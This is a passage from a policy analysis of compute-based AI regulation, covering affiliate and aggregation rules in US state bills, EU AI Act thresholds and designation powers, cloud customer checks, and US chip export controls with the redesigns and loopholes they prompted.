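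The table shows whether the laboratory in the example counts as large under each test.

| Test | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Large | Large |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Not large | Large |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Not large | Large if the group spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years |

The July text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another entity "through an intermediary", and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, the definition covers a retailer that owns the laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly, so a group could escape the test by removing the holding company.

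The drafters probably lost the word "directly" while shortening a definition like California's. The text has similar slips elsewhere, such as citing the compute threshold as "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. The threshold is in paragraph 12, and *l* is the twelfth letter. A court would probably correct such errors, and the revised bill that Hashim and colleagues discuss may already fix them.

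### Contractors and consortia in the EU

The EU doesn't need an affiliate rule to decide whether a model is in its top tier. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the model, regardless of who ran the chips, and the tier doesn't depend on revenue. If two sister companies each do half the training, both halves count toward the model's total. The EU would still have to decide which company is the provider.

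A contractor's work counts as the client's own work. For a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but the provider may be the consortium itself, depending on the circumstances.

Suppose five universities train a model together, each contributing 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on publicly funded computers. None has used more than about $3 million worth of computing, but the total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. If one university coordinates the project, it would normally have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the whole model. It would also need compute estimates from the other four, which it doesn't control.

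Crossing the threshold can bring extra duties for public projects, which often publish their models for anyone to use. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the Act's documentation duties, but only below 10^25 FLOP. An open consortium that crosses the threshold therefore takes on the documentation duties as well as the top-tier ones.

Some research projects fall outside the rules altogether because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. After a public consultation, the Commission raised its proposed lower threshold to 10^23 FLOP. It did so because several of the smaller models in its earlier examples came from academic groups or non-profits and served only research, and it decided that they were not typical of the models the Act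 should cover.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that share computing facilities. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster points out. If five California universities split a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations equally, each would use 2.2 × 10^25, and on the narrow reading of SB 53 none would be a frontier developer. If one university rented all the chips for the same run on behalf of the others, it would be a frontier developer. It would probably also count as a large developer, since many big research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals.

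### Training runs divided among cloud accounts

Rules that treat linked companies as one developer work only if somebody notices that the companies are training the same model. Cloud providers are well placed to notice this, but each one sees only its own customers.

If a developer divides 10^26 operations equally among 12 providers, each supplies about 8.3 × 10^24, worth about $10 million. A rule requiring providers to report customers above 10^26 operations would produce no reports. To catch the developer, providers would have to keep records on customers at less than a tenth of that threshold, and someone would have to combine the records from all 12. If providers record only customers above 10^25 operations, a developer needs at least ten accounts to stay unrecorded. Lowering the level to 10^24 raises the number of accounts needed to 100, but it also means recording every customer that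 buys about $1.25 million or more of computing.

Many of those customers would be banks, drug companies and film studios that aren't training large models. A provider can measure how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the chips are computing. The 12 accounts could also be in different names, so the provider would need to know who owns each customer. A rule aimed at a few evasive developers therefore requires records about many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

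In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed customer checks of this kind. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional threshold for those reports of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster housed in a single data centre. A run divided between two sites would have fallen outside it, even if the same provider owned both.

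The reporting duty was based on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked before the department issued a final rule. The customer checks came from a separate order from January 2021. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, but that requirement too would have missed a customer who split a run into smaller pieces.

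#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The federal government now requires customer checks for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

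*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that in 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau took the position that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in another country. The rule closes this gap, and the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop such circumvention.

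Under the rule's own aggregation test, a volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, either at one data centre or across "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked centres are those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit values scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's upper threshold.

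Because the rule adds linked sites together, an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, and each rental would be below the limit. If the customer then connected the sites to train one model, the sites might count as linked, but an operator that didn't know about the others probably wouldn't know it needed a licence. The American government would need to combine the operators' records to notice the connection.

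The Bureau's introduction to the rule is unclear about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. It refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If the limit applies to all of them together, a data centre renting 26 chips to each of 30 small Chinese firms would exceed it, with 780 chips in total, although none of the firms could train a large model.

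Operators must investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator can't tell which customers have a Chinese parent without asking, so in practice it has to check all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. Data centres that were already providing significant volumes to such customers have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't require anyone to report a training run, and it doesn't cover an American developer that splits a run within the United States.

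### The 50% ownership rule

A year earlier, the Commerce Department had tried a much broader ownership test. Exporters need a licence to supply certain goods to foreign companies on the department's Entity List. Until September 2025, a restriction on a listed company did not automatically extend to its subsidiaries, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, so the company could keep buying through a subsidiary that the department had not named. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes the broader test as an attempt to close this loophole.

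The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. The department copied the approach from the Treasury's sanctions rules. The owners' shares counted "individually or in aggregate" (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). If one listed company held 30% of a chip buyer and another held 25%, the total was 55% and the rule covered the buyer, even if the two owners had never cooperated.

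Indirect ownership also counted. Under the Treasury's method, if a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the restrictions apply to all three, even though the listed company's economic share of the third is only a quarter.

Unlike the 50% rule, SB 53's control test would not link the listed companies with 30% and 25% stakes to the buyer unless one of them controlled it. But it would cover a company in which a 45% shareholder chose the whole board, which the 50% rule would not cover. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, but a company can avoid it by selling a few shares.

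According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, the rule "significantly expanded the scope" of export controls. The newly covered companies are hard to count because the rule was designed to reach companies the department had not named. Exporters had to research each buyer's owners instead of looking up its name on a list. Fenwick reports that this was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership information. The rule also did not distinguish between a subsidiary created to get around the restrictions and one that had made the same harmless product for decades.

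The rule was in force for only six weeks. On 10 November 2025, the department suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China, though Thompson Hine notes that the suspension applied to companies from every country. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless the department acted again.

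A few days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China extended its own concession on the same schedule, suspending its export controls on 16 American companies and organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments have therefore treated the restrictions as bargaining chips, and the American suspension doesn't indicate that the department thought its rule covered too many companies. The Bureau has not yet considered the public comments on the rule and plans to do so in later rulemaking.

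The suspension leaves in place a separate ownership test for advanced AI chips. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China still needs a licence to receive these chips, whether or not the parent is on a list.

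## Chip export controls and the attempts to stop design-arounds

The ownership tests for chip buyers all depend on which chips are restricted. Since October 2022, the United States has set limits on the speed of a single chip, not on the total computation used to train a model. Nvidia redesigned its products to fit under the first limits within about a month. A year later, the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover the new designs.

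### The 2022 limits and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export an advanced AI chip to China only if the chip met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Interconnect bandwidth matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave fast chips idle.

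Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values. Its score was 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was as fast as the A100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The H800 followed in 2023 as a version of the much faster H100, with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

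Because a chip had to reach both limits to be covered, lowering either one was enough to exempt it from the controls. Nvidia lowered the link speed, which affected its customers less because engineers can partly make up for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the standard formula the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run was below the EU's upper threshold but produced one of the strongest open models of its time.

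In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced these limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which reports that some unrestricted chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule removed the bandwidth test. If BIS had only lowered the bandwidth limit to 400 GB/s, Nvidia could have reduced its chips' bandwidth again.

### Total processing performance and performance density

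The 2023 rule kept the figure of 4,800 and applied it to speed alone. It also defined the measure of speed, called total processing performance (TPP), more exactly, after exporters complained that nobody agreed on what an "operation" was:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each value. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion of them a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, as before. The A800 has the same TPP, and the H800 has about 15,800. The new test covered both chips regardless of the speed of their links.

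A limit on each chip's speed leaves another way out, which is to buy more chips that are each slower. The Bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, to prevent what it called the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The formula is

performance density = TPP / die area,

where the die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, measured in square millimetres. The A100's die is 826 mm², which gives a density of 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0.

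Splitting a chip into smaller ones reduces the TPP of each piece but leaves its density unchanged. If a manufacturer split the A100 into three separate chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 on about 275 mm², a density of 6.0. The rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would still need a licence. If the manufacturer split it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall below the rule's threshold. But a buyer would need four times as many chips to do the same work, with more links between them, which makes large training runs slower and more expensive.

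The density formula also has an anti-evasion provision, which counts only the chip area made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced manufacturing. Otherwise a company could lower its chip's density by attaching cheap, older silicon that did nothing.

Below these limits is a lower tier for chips that the Bureau thought a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips with

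- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit within these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, and its die is 814 mm², which gives a density of about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it still needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July the government said it would grant the licences.

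The new test didn't stop chip redesigns, but it made them much less useful to buyers. The A800 was as fast as the chip it replaced, while the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP.

### The RTX 4090

The clearest case of a product outside the rule's main target is the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia released in October 2022 for people who play video games. It performs about 165 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is

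2 × 165 × 16 = 5,280.

The 2022 rule did not cover Nvidia's gaming card because the card exchanges data at only about 64 GB/s, roughly a tenth of the old limit. The card is slow at this because a games computer normally has only one card and doesn't need fast links, not because Nvidia was trying to escape the rule. When the Bureau removed the bandwidth test to catch the A800, the rule no longer separated data-centre chips from fast consumer ones.

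The 4090 can run finished models and train small ones, and in late 2023 the press reported that Chinese workshops were refitting the cards with coolers for use in servers. But it has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and its slow links to other cards make it a poor choice for training a large model.

#### How the rule spared most consumer chips

The rule excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Baker McKenzie gives high-end gaming chips as an example. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 on a 379 mm² die, which gives it a density of 8.2, higher than the A100's. Without the exclusion, the density test would have made it subject to the same licence requirement as a data-centre chip. Because density rises as manufacturing improves, the test would have covered cheaper and cheaper gaming hardware over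 time.

The 4090, a games card, was too fast for this exclusion, but it qualified for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which also applies to the lower tier of data-centre chips. An exporter using the exception to ship to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo notifies the Bureau and waits up to 25 days for an answer. Shipments to the other countries that the rule covers need no notice. The exception is much less burdensome than applying for a licence to export to China, which the Bureau reviewed with a presumption of denial, but the Bureau can still refuse a shipment.

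Nvidia also made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,710. The difference in speed was small for most gamers.

The table compares the main chips. Link speeds are in GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
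| H800 | About 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,280 | 8.7 | 64 | Not covered | Covered, but eligible for the notification exception |
| RTX 4080 | About 3,120 | 8.2 | 64 | Not covered | Excluded as a consumer chip |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

Since the Bureau changed the test, which brought the RTX 4090 under the controls, faster hardware has widened their coverage further. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, above the 4,800 limit for consumer chips. Its Chinese version has about 4,750. If gaming cards keep getting faster and the limit stays the same, cheaper cards will eventually cross it too.

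### More countries, computers and clusters

The 2023 rule widened coverage by country as well as by how it measured chips. The Bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It therefore extended the licence requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to roughly 40 more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

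The Bureau reviews applications for most buyers in these countries with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Saudi hospital that orders a server for medical imaging will therefore probably get it, but its supplier still has to apply for a licence because other buyers might send the same kind of server on to China.

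The rules also cover any general-purpose computer that contains even one restricted chip. An exporter had asked the Bureau to exempt these computers unless someone had installed the chip to avoid the licence requirement. The Bureau refused, saying it needed the provision to stop people from evading the controls by putting chips into larger products. The exemption would have spared honest sellers, but officials would have had to find out why each manufacturer had used the chip. The Bureau confirmed that specialised equipment such as DNA sequencers does not normally count as a computer under the rules.

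Another control, dating from 2022, applies to the combined performance of many chips. It restricts supplies for a "supercomputer", defined as a system that can perform at least 10^17 double-precision operations a second (or twice as many single-precision ones) within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s running at peak double-precision speed would reach that threshold.

Because the volume is fixed, computers scattered around a country are not added together, and the Bureau confirmed that machines connected over long distances by the internet do not count. The fixed volume also gives operators a reason to spread a cluster over a larger space. One commenter worried that a Chinese operator could exceed the limit later by quietly adding parts from other suppliers, so exporters might have to get a statement of intended use from every computer installation in China, whatever its size. The Bureau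 replied that exporters need only evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. Another commenter pointed out that the rule could block the sale of an ordinary laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. The Bureau replied that its definition was clear enough.

Complexity can further widen a rule's practical effect. A commenter told the Bureau that smaller companies unsure of the 2022 rule would "over-comply" and turn away legal business. The Bureau disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

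### Whether the wider coverage was intended

The Bureau openly acknowledged the expansion, writing that the two new tiers "expand the scope of control" to include chips below the old limits that were still useful for training military AI, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. On this view, the comparison with the 2022 rule is unfair because that rule had failed at its purpose, and its replacement was meant to cover what it had missed.

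This argument is persuasive for the A800 and H800. They were the same chips the government had meant to stop, but with slower links, and DeepSeek's use of the H800 shows how little protection the slower links gave. Covering them made the rule match its target, so it was not scope expansion in the sense used here. Much the same is true of smaller data-centre chips, although the Bureau acted before anyone had shown that a buyer could combine large numbers of them efficiently enough to matter.

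That argument is less persuasive for the RTX 4090. The Bureau deliberately excluded slower consumer chips and gave faster ones a lighter procedure, which suggests that it didn't regard games cards as equivalent to data-centre chips. It had reason to keep some watch on the 4090, because workshops were converting the cards. But the rule covered the 4090 because the card exceeded a threshold that was chosen a year earlier as one part of a two-part test and wasn't meant to identify dangerous chips by itself.

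The Saudi hospital is a harder case. The Bureau deliberately covered buyers like it, but only to find the few who would pass chips on, so the hospital itself was not the target. Whether the burden is worth it depends on how many chips were reaching China through these countries, and the Bureau gave no figure in its explanation.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, and restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Three of its provisions resemble the aggregation rules in AI safety laws.

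The weight control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. Its count of operations, like California's, included later training as well as the original run.

The control also covered foreign models made by further training a covered model. Without that provision, a company abroad could have obtained the weights lawfully, fine-tuned them for an hour and sent the result to a third country as a new foreign product. Counting an hour of fine-tuning makes more sense in an export rule than under the wide reading of California's SB 53, where it looks absurd. The export rule aims to control where the weights go, and so little training leaves nearly all of the original model's abilities intact. The company would have needed a licence to send the modified weights abroad, but would not have had to write a safety framework for a model it didn't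 build.

The third provision dealt with small chip orders. The rule exempted them up to 26.9 million units of TPP for each recipient in a calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance came to roughly

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips.

Counting purchases by calendar year stopped a buyer from splitting a large order into smaller ones. It would also have covered a university that bought 1,000 H100s in March and another 1,000 in September after winning a grant. A buyer trying to evade the rule could still have bought 1,700 in December and 1,700 in January, because the count restarted each year.

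For larger orders, the rule set national limits. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts them at 50,000 chips for unverified buyers in each middle-tier country, or 100,000 if the country's government reached an agreement with Washington. Partly to prevent smuggling, the limits would have restricted buyers in most countries.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which chip companies and allied governments had objected to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised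 a replacement. Since the Bureau never enforced the rule, nobody knows how many harmless orders or modified models it would have caught.

The regulations formally remained in place for another 18 months. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* warned companies not to rely on non-enforcement in their long-term plans. It also noted that the government was imposing many of the same security measures and customer checks through individual deals, such as those with countries in the Middle East. These deals burden fewer companies, but outsiders can't easily see their conditions.

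### Chip controls in late 2026

The US government relaxed its rules on chip sales to China at the start of the year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested by an American third party, and guard against remote access by unauthorized users.

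Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the limits for this treatment as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the level at which the controls still cover a gaming card. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limit just above them.

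In November the Bureau widened the controls again with a new rule. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under an arms embargo, but the Commerce Secretary decided that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a Brazilian bank but can send them to an American bank's branch in Brazil without one.

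When a factory makes an advanced processor for a designer that the US government hasn't approved, the rules presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. This stops designers from passing off AI chips as something else, but a company designing processors for cars may also have to prove that they aren't data-centre chips. The November rule also tightens this presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, it leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

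Export rules normally don't cover foreign products with a small enough share of American parts. The November rule also removes that exemption when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre covered by the new restrictions. In that case, putting American chips in a foreign-made server no longer exempts the server from the licence requirement.

The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It also removes most of the Diffusion rule's licence exceptions, apparently including the yearly allowance for small orders. The test for data centres, set at 12 million units of TPP, also adds chips together, but it measures the computing power a site provides to restricted customers, not what a buyer orders in a year.

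Tom's Hardware describes another draft from 2026 that would have revived controls based on order size. Buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed government approval before getting a licence, even in allied countries, and orders of 200,000 or more would have required investment in American AI infrastructure. The November rule includes neither condition.

With the repeal, no American export rule restricts a model's weights because of the compute used to train it. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act's July text still count later training toward 10^26 operations, but they regulate how developers manage risk and do not restrict the export of weights.

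## Powers to cover models below the threshold

The clauses described so far change what counts toward a compute total or where a limit is set, so a developer can still stay below the threshold by using a method the drafters didn't foresee. The broadest remedy is to stop relying on the total. A law can cover any model that performs as well as one above the threshold, or it can let an official designate particular models. Using less compute is then not enough to avoid the law, but a developer can no longer tell from its own records whether the law applies.

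### California's equivalent-performance clause

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, began with a clause of the first kind. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early text, the bill covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if people could reasonably expect it to have "similar performance capabilities" to such a model on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The bill later specified that the comparison was with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

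This dealt with distillation, reused weights and cheap fine-tuning without naming them. It also tied the law to a level of ability that developers could reach more cheaply every year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, the rate cited earlier for language models, that compute falls tenfold in about two and a half years. The table starts from the end of 2024 and holds the price of computing at $125 million per 10^26 operations.

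| Date | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10^26 | $125 million |
| Mid-2027 | 10^25 | $12.5 million |
| End of 2029 | 10^24 | $1.25 million |
| Mid-2032 | 10^23 | $125,000 |

The halving time is uncertain. If it were a year, each step in the table would take 40 months instead of 30, and if it were six months, each would take 20. Falling chip prices would lower the costs further. Under any of these assumptions, the clause would eventually have covered university groups and small companies that nobody in 2024 would have called frontier developers. They might use no more training compute than before, and would be covered only because of the clause.

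Supporters could reply that this was the purpose. If a model from 2024 was capable enough to need a safety plan, an equally capable model from 2029 needs one too, whatever it cost to train. That reply is fair as long as the danger stays the same, but it weakens once hundreds of equally capable models are in circulation, because a safety plan for one more does little to reduce the total risk.

In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters say that it set standards for models above 10^26 operations, "and other models with similar capabilities", and that these models cost over $100 million to train. That figure was about right in 2024 for models above the threshold, but within a year or two the similar-capabilities clause would have extended the bill to models that cost less.

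#### A yardstick nobody had built

Developers would also have struggled to apply the test. At the end of 2024, no model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that existed only as a projection. It could have used scaling laws to extrapolate from smaller models, but two competent teams might reach different answers, particularly for abilities that improve in jumps. Benchmarks also become less useful once most new models score close to full marks, because equal scores are then weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

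A wrong answer could have had serious consequences, because the April 2024 text of California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) required developers to certify facts about their models to the state and would have expanded the crime of perjury as a result. The performance clause would also have affected the bill's customer checks, because the compute threshold that triggered them would have fallen along with the figures in the table. By the end of 2029, a cloud provider might have had to question a customer who spent $1.25 million.

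The early bill let a developer avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant concluding that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. This would have helped the owner of a small, harmless model, but only after the owner had done enough testing to support the conclusion. A California State Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption.

#### From performance to price

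By July, the $100 million cost test had replaced the performance clause in the definition that Orrick (2024) quoted. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the late version let a state agency change the compute thresholds after 2027 but not the dollar amounts.

That restriction would have left the agency very little power to keep up with improving methods. At the price used here, $100 million buys 8 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model at that level would have cost $12.5 million and still not been covered. The bill's first version would have covered cheaper models every year, but its last version, like New York's original RAISE Act, would have exempted larger models as prices fell.

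Newsom vetoed the bill despite the narrowing, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature had removed the one clause that could have covered a small but capable general model, though that clause would probably have missed a specialised model with mediocre scores on general benchmarks.

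### Designation under the EU AI Act

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model belongs in the top tier because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and no minimum amount of compute applies.

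Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
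- the number of registered end users.

Some of these criteria have little to do with capability. A modest model built into accounting software across Europe could qualify partly because so many firms depend on it, since a fault in it would spread widely. The power therefore addresses the risk of wide reliance on one model, as well as closing an evasion route.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold could fill several of the gaps described earlier. For example, the student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP on public text from a much larger teacher stays below 10^25 under the counting rules. If it performed like the best models on the market, the Commission could designate it anyway, without having to establish how much compute went into the teacher.

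The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve, whereas California's would have stayed at the 2024 level. A company that reproduces a three-year-old frontier model for a few million euros would be covered under the California clause but probably not under the European standard, unless the model qualified because of its reach. The European approach keeps the group of regulated companies small, but it fits the danger less well, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 can still do so after better models appear.

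#### Contesting a designation

The Commission has to justify a designation, whereas models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to be covered. The provider can ask for a reassessment at least six months after the decision, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong can challenge it in the EU's courts, though its duties normally continue in the meantime.

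Six months is a long time for a model that may be out of date within a year. A small company's model could stay designated for most of its commercial life, even if the company eventually won its challenge.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under this power. The Act requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should become public. The lack of designations is weak evidence that the power is unnecessary, since the Commission could fine providers only from August 2026 and the leading models are far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold anyway. Small models that nobody has reported would be harder to find, because a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission. Officials depend on published test results, complaints and the scientific panel to find them. If the developer has released a model's weights before the Commission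 designates it, the designation can't recall the copies.

#### Small models in the lower tier

The Commission's guidelines contain a similar exception for models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, which can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, they perform a wide range of different tasks competently. A model above that figure can also fall outside the category, and the guidelines give the example of one trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech.

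Nobody has to designate a model for the lower tier, so the provider must judge for itself whether its model is covered. A company that spends about $62,500 training a language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP can't be certain that its compute total keeps it outside the rules. For now, such models are rarely general enough to be covered. But at the rate of improvement used above, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP at the start of 2028 would match one trained with 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines appeared in July 2025. It could then become common for models below the threshold to be covered, without any change to the text.

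### Official discretion in the United States

The federal government has acted against particular models without using a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this as part of a licensing system in practice. A developer could not have avoided such an order by training more efficiently, and no statute set the point at which one would be issued.

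The administration has since made coverage harder to predict. It reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models" in early August but didn't publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. Secret terms are hard to design around, but they are just as hard for an honest company to follow if officials haven't already contacted it.

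Two of the bills now before Congress would put powers of this kind into law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current practice. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

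The SAFE draft would also give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, calls these powers "targeted" and says they are meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

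Both bills concern frontier AI, so their reach depends on how the final texts define it. If a definition kept 10^26 operations as the threshold, a capable model trained with a tenth of that would not be covered, and the official could not use the power to judge whether it was dangerous. If the definition were based on capability, the developer of the smaller model would need to test it before knowing whether they had to apply for approval.

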